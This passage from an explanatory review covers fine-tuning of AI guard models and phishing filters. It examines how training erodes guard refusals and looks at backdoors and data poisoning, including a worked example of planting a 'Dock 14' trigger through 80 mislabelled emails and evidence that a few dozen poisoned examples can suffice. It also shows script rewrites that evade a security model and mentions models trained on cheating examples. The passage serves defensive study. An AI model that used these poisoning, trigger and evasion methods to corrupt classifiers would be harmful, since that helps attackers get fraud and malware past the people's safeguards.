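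The small number of prompts matters a lot for Llama Guard 3, whose refusals rose from one to three, but less for Granite, whose fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance. Results also vary between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general chat models five times with different random seeds and tested them on 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% to 82% of the prompts, depending on the seed. Hossain and colleagues report no repeat runs.

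### Measuring movement inside the models

Hossain and colleagues trace the damage to the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record the activations at the last token.
2. Average each group separately. The difference between the two averages is a direction that points from harmless to harmful.
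3. Combine copies of this difference, multiplied by five, with the ways individual prompts differ from their group's average. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the 32 directions along which this collection varies most.
4. Run the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and measure how far the activations have moved along those directions.

If U projects activations onto the 32 directions, and h_old and h_new are the activations before and after training, then

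drift = average of ‖U(h_new − h_old)‖

The drift ratio divides this by the total movement in all directions. The Fisher score is the distance between the averages of the two groups divided by the groups' combined spread, so a higher score means a clearer separation. CKA compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another before and after training, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. These are the values at the final layer:

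| Model | Version | Drift | Drift ratio | Cosine similarity to original | Distance between groups | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 12.19 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 48.64 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With FW-SSR | 30.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 11.36 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 12.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
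| | Fine-tuned | 45.99 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 9.97 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | With FW-SSR | 38.00 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 11.25 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Original | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 11.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 17.21 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 7.94 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | With FW-SSR | 17.17 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 8.64 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that CKA and the Fisher score predict a guard's behaviour better than drift does, but the evidence for this is weak outside Granite. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both had a CKA of 0.83 after fine-tuning, yet refusals rose in Llama Guard 3 and fell from seven to one in WildGuard. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly despite the drop in refusals.

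It looks suspicious that four of Granite's measures are zero to two decimal places when its drift is 48.64. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a total collapse of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But the same pattern would appear if the software had recorded the fine-tuned model's activations as all zeros, for example after a numerical overflow. Harmful and harmless prompts would then have the same average activation, and similarity to the original model would be zero. The drift would still be large because it would measure the size of the original activations along the 32 directions.

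A numerical fault is only an inference, which the paper doesn't confirm. It would also explain the incoherent outputs, and why about 190 small updates destroyed one model's structure when the same recipe left the other two with a CKA of 0.83. Repeating the run at higher numerical precision would test for such a fault and take little compute.

### Are specialised classifiers more brittle?

Hossain and colleagues offer the specialisation hypothesis, which suggests that a guard concentrates its safety behaviour in a few internal directions. This makes it efficient but fragile, because training that disturbs those directions damages all of that behaviour at once. Granite's refusal rate fell by 85 percentage points, compared with about 55 in earlier work on general-purpose models, and 77% of the movement in its activations was along the 32 directions.

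The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompts used to find the directions included only 38 different harmful ones and 20 different harmless ones. Their activations can vary along at most 57 directions: 37 within the harmful group, 19 within the harmless group, and one between the two groups' averages. The 32 strongest must include many differences in topic and wording unrelated to safety, so much of any change would probably be along those 32. If Granite's activations really were recorded as zeros, the 77% would describe only the original model.

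A proper test would measure how many directions each guard relies on before training, then check whether the more concentrated guards break more easily. Karne's results provide a hint for Llama Guard 3. A single "harm" direction flagged 3% of the indirectly worded requests that a chat model answered and 23% of those it refused, close to the guard's own 4% and 26%. In Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard, one direction flagged about 14 percentage points fewer requests than the guard itself in both groups. Llama Guard 3 therefore seems quite concentrated, yet Hossain and colleagues attribute its milder damage to a more distributed structure.

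Granite also has about a quarter as many parameters as either of the other two models. The hypothesis is plausible, but three models and one doubtful run are not enough to support it.

### Penalising movement in the safety directions

FW-SSR, short for Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, tries to keep the activations in place during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

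total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

penalty = average of ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖², summed over the chosen layers

Here U(h_new − h_old) is a list of 32 movements, one per direction, and F multiplies each by its own weight. Because the penalty squares the result, moving along a direction with a weight of 1.5 is penalised nine times as much as moving equally far along one with a weight of 0.5. FW-SSR penalises changes inside the model, whereas InstructReplay, the remedy in the previous section, penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

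The weight of a direction is the average of (Uh)² along it, scaled so that the 32 weights average 1. Hossain and colleagues call this an approximation of Fisher information, which normally measures how sensitive a model's output is to a small change, but their formula only measures how large the activations are. The method could therefore protect some directions that have large activations but little influence on the verdict.

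The strength λ adapts during training. Every 20 steps, the trainer compares the gradient of the task loss with that of the penalty by computing their cosine similarity s, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are directly opposed. It then computes

target λ = λ · (1 − s/2)

and moves λ 5% of the way towards that target. When the two gradients conflict, λ rises and the protection gets stronger.

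The adaptation can hardly have mattered in this experiment. Even in complete conflict, the target is only 1.5 times λ, so each adjustment raises λ by at most 2.5%. About 190 steps allow nine adjustments, which could raise λ from its initial 0.1 to at most 0.125. The result tables compare only the full method with no defence, so they don't show whether the weights helped.

With FW-SSR, Granite refused 15 of the 20 prompts after fine-tuning, close to the original 17, and its CKA was 0.98. If the unprotected run had a numerical fault, part of this recovery may just be the absence of that fault. The gains for the other two models were only two and three prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

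### WildGuard's attack success rate

A larger test on WildGuard gave more impressive results. Hossain and colleagues took harmful prompts from four public benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

| Version of WildGuard | Overall | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 17.1% | 27.0% | 9.4% | 13.0% | 18.8% |
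| Fine-tuned with FW-SSR | 3.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 392 prompts, with 36 successful attacks on the original model, 67 after fine-tuning and 14 with the defence. A sample of that size is far better evidence than 20 prompts, and the pattern is the same on all four benchmarks.

It's less clear what counts as a successful attack on a classifier. The judge apparently rated the text that WildGuard produced. If so, wrongly labeling a harmful prompt "safe" would count as a failed attack, because the label itself is harmless text. The 3.6% would then measure how often WildGuard wrote something harmful rather than how often it missed a harmful prompt, which is the rate that matters for a phishing filter.

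The measurements don't support the proposed explanation for the improvement well either. Hossain and colleagues say that FW-SSR sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, and WildGuard's Fisher score did rise from 0.97 to 1.08. But it also rose, to 1.01, in the unprotected run, where attack success nearly doubled. The penalty also barely reduced the drift it targets, which was 17.17 with the penalty and 17.21 without it. Something in the training probably helped WildGuard, but these measurements don't identify it.

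Attack success on prompts about physical harm was 0% before and after ordinary fine-tuning but 10% with the FW-SSR defence, though the increase may come from a single prompt. Hossain and colleagues attribute it to the small set of probe prompts, which covered physical harm poorly. They didn't test deliberately hostile training data, and say that this needs a separate study.

### Guards fine-tuned on labelled examples

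Other researchers have fine-tuned guards on examples labeled safe or unsafe and then counted the guards' own verdicts. These experiments are closer to how a company would update a phishing filter. After fine-tuning, the guards usually caught more harmful messages but also raised more false alarms.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 examples after a simulated change in the messages it received. Across five runs, the fine-tuned model caught an average of 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe material, but in four of them it blocked too many harmless items to meet the standard they had set. Adding a small second classifier that reads the guard's activations and corrects likely mistakes brought all five runs within the standard.

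*Membrane* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. After training on new kinds of attack, Llama Guard 3 reached an average F1 of 92.0 but refused between 8.5% and 18.6% of harmless requests.

Karne's experiments show how much the choice of training examples matters. Karne used LoRA to train Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and various harmless prompts. In some versions, each harmful request appeared in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. The main test used 105 new, indirectly worded harmful requests, all of which a chat model would have answered. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

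| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with a harm word flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as found, ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts that sound harmful | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
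| Three wordings of both harmful and harmless prompts | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

The third row is the most worrying. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a standard way to reduce false alarms, and every label was meant to be correct. Yet the guard's catch rate for indirect harmful requests fell from about a quarter to almost zero. According to Karne, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe because most of the added prompts used it. In the fourth row, indirect wording appeared only in harmful training requests, so the guard made the opposite mistake and began to flag harmless requests worded that way.

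A phishing filter could go wrong in the same way. An owner tired of false alarms might add hundreds of genuine payment reminders and delivery notices to the training set, labelled "legitimate". If few phishing examples were written in that style, the filter might start letting through emails like the one from the Parcel Desk. Karne's last row suggests that including each style of writing under both labels would help.

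Karne also tried to reduce false alarms caused by words such as "kill" in harmless questions about computers. Adding harmless prompts that contained such words, in all three wordings, lowered the error rate in the last column from 9.4% to 6.8%. A penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless examples lowered it further, to 4.8%. The guard still caught 87.6% of the indirect harmful requests.

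Fine-tuning damaged the guards' choice of label but did not train them to output anything outside their label set, because all of these training examples ended in a valid verdict.

### Guards trained on hostile data

Two studies tested deliberately hostile data, which Hossain and colleagues' experiment didn't include. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that regularly retrains a guard on variations of newly discovered attacks. It assumed that an attacker could influence a few of the examples labelled unsafe, but couldn't change any labels or influence the harmless examples.

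Poisoning 1% of the training data, or about 60 of 6,000 examples, was enough to make Llama Guard 4 block nearly any chosen kind of harmless message. When the target was JSON text, the guard flagged 100% of harmless questions in JSON and at most 8% of the same questions in other formats. When the target was professional law, it flagged 98% of questions on that subject. Guards retrained without the poisoned examples flagged almost none of these questions.

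Huang and colleagues also planted backdoors that made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful prompts containing the trigger. A phisher has similar access to a filter that retrains on reported emails, so careful labelling alone may not keep the filter safe.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a Llama guard with 1 billion parameters by poisoning 10% of its training data. When the trigger was present, the share of toxic prompts that the guard labelled safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%. The guard was already poor at this task, so the backdoor accounts for only about 38 percentage points of the final figure. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%, so an owner who tested only those would not have noticed the backdoor.

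## How fine-tuning produces valid labels that are wrong

The owner of that backdoored guard would have found nothing wrong with its output format either. A false label is still in the label set, so it satisfies every output constraint. The label mass can also stay high, as in the toy model of the parcel email. To find the error, the owner has to compare the model's labels with the correct ones on test emails of the kind it gets wrong.

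An attacker can tamper with the training data so that the model learns to output valid but wrong labels. A model can also learn to make these errors from data no one has tampered with, by learning a cue that happens to occur with one label.

### How a trigger comes to mean "legitimate"

Suppose a company retrains its filter on 10,000 labelled emails, half of them phishing. An outside contributor supplied 80 of the emails, all phishing emails that end with the line "Handled by Dock 14", and labelled them "legitimate".

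A simple model shows what the filter learns. Let s be the score for "phishing" minus the score for "legitimate":

s = c + t · g

Here c is the evidence from the rest of the email, g is 1 if the line is present and 0 otherwise, and t is the weight the filter gives the line. With two allowed labels, the probability of "phishing" is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). If c = 3 for the parcel email, this probability is 95%.

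The 80 planted emails push the filter towards "legitimate", but thousands of correctly labelled phishing emails keep c near 3. Training can fit both groups by making t strongly negative. If t reaches −6, the parcel email with the line has s = −3, and the filter labels it "legitimate" with 95% confidence. Without the line, the filter still labels the email "phishing" with 95% confidence.

Ordinary test emails don't contain the trigger line, so the filter's accuracy on them stays the same. The backdoor can even raise the test score if planted emails get into the test set. If the company sets aside a random 15% of the 10,000 emails for testing, the test set will include about 12 planted emails with false labels, and the filter's answer will count as correct each time the trigger works.

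The trigger can be a feature of the writing style instead of a specific phrase. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers such as a rare word, an extra sentence, an unusual order of clauses, an archaic style, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. An owner could find a repeated line by searching the training data, but would have much more trouble noticing that 80 emails put their subordinate clauses first.

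### A few dozen examples may be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the size of the fine-tuning set makes little difference to the effect of a given number of planted examples. By that finding, 80 planted emails should matter about as much in a set of 100,000 as in a set of 1,000. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one test, a three-word trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests. In another, a trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested, answer in German.

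In the German test, the backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. At 100,000 examples, that is less than 0.1% of the data. For this test, Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate with k poisoned examples among n in total:

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

Solving for k shows that raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about 5 to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The curve is less useful for estimating the number itself, because it predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, whereas the experiments needed 50 to 90.

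The number needed to pass 80% also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, it fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate rose sixteenfold. Choosing the learning rate requires control over the training, which somebody who only contributes data doesn't have.

The paper is better known for its experiments on pretraining, the much longer training that creates a model. In those experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to make models write gibberish after a trigger, but 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

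None of these backdoors produced a false label, so a phishing filter could need a different number of poisoned examples. Changing one word of output may be easier to learn than switching to German, but the filter also has to override everything in the email that points to fraud. The closest figure from a classifier is similar. As described in the previous section, about 60 poisoned examples in 6,000 made Llama Guard 4 block chosen kinds of harmless message.

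If the count does carry over, a company can't protect itself by limiting the share of its data that comes from outside. In a set of 100,000 emails, a 1% limit still allows 1,000 outside emails, more than ten times what the German backdoor needed.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where poisoned examples did almost nothing until they added clean ones. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

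Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. In a training set of fixed size, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". That figure rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. The classifier almost never labelled digits without the patch "7".

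Poisoned examples alone don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the trigger. If a is the effect of the task (or the shape of the digit) and b is the effect of the trigger, these examples fix only the sum, a + b = 1. According to Clarke and colleagues, the model then tends to associate the planted behaviour with the task. Clean examples have the same task without the planted behaviour, so adding them pushes a towards 0, and b has to rise towards 1.

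This is compatible with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because in the harmful-request test Souly and colleagues always included as many untriggered harmful questions with refusals as poisoned ones. Those examples already provided the contrast between triggered and untriggered questions, so more clean data added little. A phishing filter's training set normally contains plenty of correctly labelled phishing, which provides the same kind of contrast. An owner who tests a suspicious batch without those examples could easily miss the effect it will have in the full set.

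Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In a separate test, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Regular retraining on clean mail might therefore weaken a backdoor in an email classifier, provided the planted emails don't stay in the training set.

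### Looking for a planted answer in the probabilities

A defence that monitors the model's output can work even if the trigger is unknown. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a planted sentence appears in training far more often than any normal answer. With 10,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the planted sentence appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. The model therefore learns to generate the planted sentence with near certainty from start to finish, whereas normal text has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than 10 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

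On Llama 3.1 8B, the detection method caught between 97% and 99% of planted outputs on average, depending on the dataset, with false alarms on 2% to 8% of clean inputs. It added almost no delay. Qwen 2.5 7B's normal answers often had very high confidence too, and on one set of multiple-choice questions the false alarms averaged 19%.

The tests don't cover planted labels. Two of the three datasets were multiple-choice, which resembles classification, but the planted output was always a long string, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. A one-word label takes perhaps one to three tokens, too few to set off the alarm. Lowering the limit to one token wouldn't help, because a good classifier often assigns more than 99% probability to a correct label.

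A detector that returns a JSON record produces the same field names and punctuation every time, so a long record could contain a run of near-certain tokens whether or not a trigger is present. If the software reads the probabilities after constrained decoding has blocked the alternatives, the forced tokens have a probability of exactly 1. Wang and colleagues themselves note that a classifier's small output space makes backdoors hard to recognise by looking for such runs. ConfGuard might still be useful on a free-text "reason" field if the attacker had planted a fixed sentence there.

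Checking the email instead of the answer avoids this limit. ONION, an older defence that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, deletes words that make a text less fluent because they may be triggers. It would work for any kind of output, but its average detection rate in their tests on Llama was only 4% to 20%. This was partly because triggers made of sentence structure or style leave no odd word to delete. Emails also contain many harmless oddities, such as order numbers and tracking codes, that it might mistake for triggers.

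### Removing parts of the model

Pruning changes a model's weights, so it can be used even when the model gives only one-word answers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested it on classification, though with BERT and film reviews. Their defender has a possibly backdoored model and some clean data, but doesn't know the trigger. In the simplest version, the defender measures how much each attention head matters for the clean data and removes the least important ones until accuracy falls below 85%. The defender then restores some heads and fine-tunes the model again. The defender hopes that the heads that matter least for clean text are the ones that respond to the trigger.

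The table shows the share of negative reviews that the model labelled positive under attack ("flipped") and its accuracy on clean reviews. One attack used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, and the other used a biblical or poetic style.

| Treatment | Structure: flipped | Structure: clean accuracy | Style: flipped | Style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 41.7% | 91.9% | 35.4% | 92.3% |
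| The same with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 91.5% | 28.2% | 91.3% |
| Pruning by importance | 31.7% | 91.6% | 30.3% | 91.3% |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 92.7% | 28.1% | 92.8% |

The best pruning method for each attack still left more than a quarter of the reviews flipped, and it beat a higher learning rate by less than two points. Some of the remaining flips may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a review as poetry can obscure its meaning. Without figures for a model that was never poisoned, it's hard to tell how many. Chapagain and colleagues show that pruning barely reduces accuracy on clean text. Pruning requires access to the weights, so a customer who can use a fine-tuned model only through a provider can't prune it.

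### Learning the command name instead of the threat

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Ryan Fetterman of Cisco studied a security model that became easier to fool even though no attacker had tampered with its training. Its developers made the model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, by training Llama 3.1 8B further on cybersecurity texts. Fetterman compared it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on scripts in PowerShell, a Microsoft language that both administrators and intruders use. The two models have the same architecture, so differences between them should come from the training.

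The main comparison used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless. Both scripts in a pair contained the same kind of suspicious command, so a model couldn't tell them apart by that alone. Fetterman kept only pairs where the model classified both scripts correctly, then interfered with parts of the network to see which ones the verdict depended on.

Interfering with four attention heads in layer 12, part of the structure inherited from Llama, cut Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama uses more heads for the same task. Security training also linked the four heads' effect on the verdict to the full names of particular commands.

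Fetterman then took malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they do.

| Kind of rewrite | Scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes, such as a command's short name in place of its full name | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands that the script assembles while running | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changes of letter case | 63 | 9 | 0 |

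Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts altered by each of four rewrites, which account for 16 of its 19 misses. These samples are too small to estimate how often real malware would get through, but they show that a model can classify the original scripts perfectly and fail on equivalent ones.

Llama's clean record may partly reflect a stronger tendency to answer "malicious". On 74 pairs without rewrites, Foundation-Sec classified every script correctly and Llama classified 95.3% correctly. Most of Llama's errors were harmless scripts that it flagged as malicious. Its average margin on malicious scripts was also about twice as large as Foundation-Sec's, so a rewrite had to shift the margin further to change the label. Lowering Foundation-Sec's threshold for "malicious" might recover some of the misses, but with more false alarms.

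With a reworded prompt that told it to judge the overall purpose of a script, Foundation-Sec caught all the scripts with the short command name. But its misses on 43 of the scripts with changed letter case rose from 5 to 12.

On the missed scripts, the heads in layer 12 still responded to the malicious content, but other parts of the network reversed their effect before the final verdict.

### A test with the indicator words removed

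Fetterman proposes a test that owners can run before deployment, using only ordinary malicious scripts. It replaces the internal representation of the suspicious command with an average over the whole vocabulary, which in effect blanks the word out, and measures the change in the margin m, the score for "malicious" minus the score for "benign":

Δ = m(command removed) − m(command present)

A negative Δ means the command was pushing the model towards "malicious", as expected. A positive Δ means the script looks more malicious to the model without the command. The owner calculates Δ for both the original and the fine-tuned model, averages it over each family of commands, and looks for families where the average has changed from negative to positive. Those are the ones to attack first in testing.

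The command family that fetches files from the web stood out, with an average Δ of −1.60 for Llama and +1.13 for Foundation-Sec. Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts that used the command's short name, which seems a good result for the test.

But the test pointed to only those four misses. The other 15 came from families it didn't flag, including a command that runs text as code, where reassembly and changes of letter case both caused misses. The test also doesn't directly explain the misses, because removing the command makes a script look more malicious, while replacing it with a short name led the model to answer "benign". Fetterman's explanation is that the short name also disrupts how the model reads the rest of the script. Families the test flags therefore deserve attention, but the rest can't be assumed safe.

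The owner of a phishing filter could easily try the same test by blanking out phrases such as "verify your account" in known phishing emails and comparing the filter with the model it was fine-tuned from. If blanking out a phrase raised the filter's phishing score but lowered the original model's, the owner could write new emails that make the same request in other words. The owner would need access to the weights of both models.

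### Learning an email style instead of the fraud

Phishing classifiers seem to learn unreliable cues too, although the evidence is messier. Bobe and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in three ways. Some saw only the Enron collection, about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s in a mostly formal business style. Others saw Enron mixed with about 6,600 emails from SpamAssassin, which includes newsletters and technical mailing lists, and about 18,600 from a newer phishing collection. A third group trained on the mix with written reasoning before each label. The scores are F1:

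| Model | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on the mix | Mix, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Bobe and colleagues interpret Llama's drop from 0.78 to 0.66 as a failure to handle varied email. They may be right, but the two scores come from differently trained models on different tests. Their tables omit the most useful result, an Enron-trained model's score on the other two collections. Gemma's 0.60 is also odd, since Gemma was trained and tested on the same narrow collection. The detector described earlier that missed nearly all the phishing in an unfamiliar collection is a much clearer example of lost accuracy on new email.

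Unreadable answers count as errors in this study, which further complicates the comparison. With reasoning, Llama had 57% accuracy but 99.9% precision. In a test with two labels, every wrong label lowers the precision of the label given, so nearly all of Llama's labels must have been right. Most of the other 43% of its answers probably contained no label that the parser could read. This failure belongs with the off-label outputs, even though it looks like poor phishing detection in the accuracy score.

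Bobe and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a verdict by comparing the output with and without it. In the mix-trained Gemma, the best model, formal and technical language counted towards "legitimate". The model classified a security newsletter as legitimate, although the collection labels it as spam, because words such as "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". A phishing email written in the style of a corporate IT department could get through for the same reason. The researchers inspected only a few cases by hand, so they can't say how many errors have this cause.

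Wrong labels in the training data may be another cause. Some are obvious, such as a "legitimate" label on an advance-fee scam from a supposed Nigerian prince. Bobe and colleagues used Gemma to find labels that contradicted its confident classifications, which flagged 17% of the Enron emails, 22% of the newer collection and 1% of SpamAssassin. Those figures are probably too high. The same model's classifications matched 91% of the labels on the mixed test set, which is hard to reconcile with confident contradictions on 18% of all the emails it checked.

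Even if only a fraction of these labels are wrong, those errors make planted labels harder to find. An owner who checked all 5,777 suspicious Enron labels by hand would find hundreds of accidental errors before reaching a few dozen deliberate ones.

### Training on altered messages

Adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct labels for altered messages, is the usual remedy when small changes fool a classifier.

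Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, tried two kinds of alteration on DistilBERT with a classification head. The first inserts, deletes or swaps about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails, often using look-alikes such as "0" for "o". The second changes the numbers that represent the words inside the model. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, it moves them by

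δ = 0.01 · g / ‖g‖

which is a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The model then trains on the ordinary loss plus half the loss after this step.

| Training | Clean test emails | 5% of characters altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| With gradient steps | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| With altered characters | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
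| With both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The altered characters account for most of the gain, and accuracy on clean emails didn't fall. But the test alterations were random and of the same kind as those in training, whereas a phisher would choose which letters to change and could keep trying until an email got through. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed phishing emails from false alarms. About 61% of the emails in this collection are legitimate, so always answering "legitimate" would beat the ordinary model's 54.5%, and some of the ordinary model's errors may have been false alarms.

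In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 messages, divided equally among ordinary scams, scams disguised by rewording, and harmless messages. A program created the disguised scams by rewriting the text in a neutral, professional tone and removing urgent demands. On a separate set of disguised scams and other messages, the trained model had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.59 for Llama without fine-tuning, both with worked examples in the prompt. Because the Llama used for comparison had not been fine-tuned even on ordinary scams, the gain over it combines learning to recognise scams in general with learning to recognise disguised ones.

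In the complete system, four simpler classifiers label each message first, and the language model is used only if they disagree. A disguised scam that all four misclassify as legitimate therefore never reaches the model that Chang and colleagues trained to catch it. If the language model outputs neither "yes" nor "no", the four classifiers vote, so the system always returns a label.

Adversarial training depends on honest labelling. It trains a model to keep an example's label, right or wrong, when the text changes slightly. If an attacker has labelled the "Dock 14" emails as legitimate, the filter learns to accept them even with a few letters altered, which could make the trigger more reliable. An attacker who controls the whole process can also skip adversarial training, or fine-tune the model on false labels afterwards.

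The extra copies could help a contributor who plants only a few emails. Chang and colleagues expanded 5,000 collected messages to 20,000 by replacing or deleting words and reordering sentences. If a company did the same with its training emails, 20 planted ones could become about 80, although some of the changes would damage the trigger. A company that wants to screen contributed emails should therefore do so before copying them.

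## Protecting a model from hostile fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data can screen that data, add its own examples or change the training method. An attacker who has the weights controls the training and will do none of this, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Building in such protection is much harder, and in published tests attackers have usually overcome it.

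Nearly all of this research is about general assistants that should refuse harmful requests. The attack trains the model to comply, and researchers then count its harmful replies.

### Screening the training data

The provider of a phishing filter can start by rejecting every training example whose answer isn't in the label set, which takes almost no effort. This removes the refusals and chatty remarks that an off-label attack relies on, but not the "Dock 14" emails, because their false label, "legitimate", is in the set.

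More elaborate methods look for examples that seem harmless but would make the model behave worse after training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the weight changes that different examples would cause, which can be similar even when the texts have nothing in common. For models fine-tuned on insecure code, the changes caused by the code resembled those for unrelated harmful behaviour that appeared later, with an AUC of up to 0.865 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *DataShield* (2026) measures how far each example shifts a model's activations towards complying with requests.

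*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has language models predict which training examples will cause misbehaviour, then removes those examples. The researchers tested it on UltraChat, a public set of conversations that already passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Misbehaviour increased least with this screening in all four models they trained, though an ordinary classifier did equally well for one of them.

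A provider could adapt the gradient method to search for training examples that make the filter rate known phishing emails as more legitimate. This search might well find the "Dock 14" emails. It would probably also flag genuine delivery notices that the owner had added to reduce false alarms, since they too push the filter toward rating emails as legitimate.

Harmful training data can also pass screening, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. One reason is that an example's effect depends on its context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that answers suited to their original setting can teach a model to respond unsafely in other settings, and warns that checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

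The effect of poisoned examples also depends on the rest of the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues report a further case of the effect they found with German answers. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a graded task, each with a prompt that made passing the only goal. The model then misbehaved in 7% of its responses, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 16%.

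### Mixing in examples of the wanted behaviour

A provider can also add safe examples to the customer's fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested two such methods on Llama 2 7B. SafeInstr adds harmful requests paired with safe answers. BEA creates a defensive backdoor by putting a secret trigger in front of its safe examples, and the provider later adds the same trigger to users' requests.

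Before fine-tuning, 3.3% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmful. The table shows the share afterwards.

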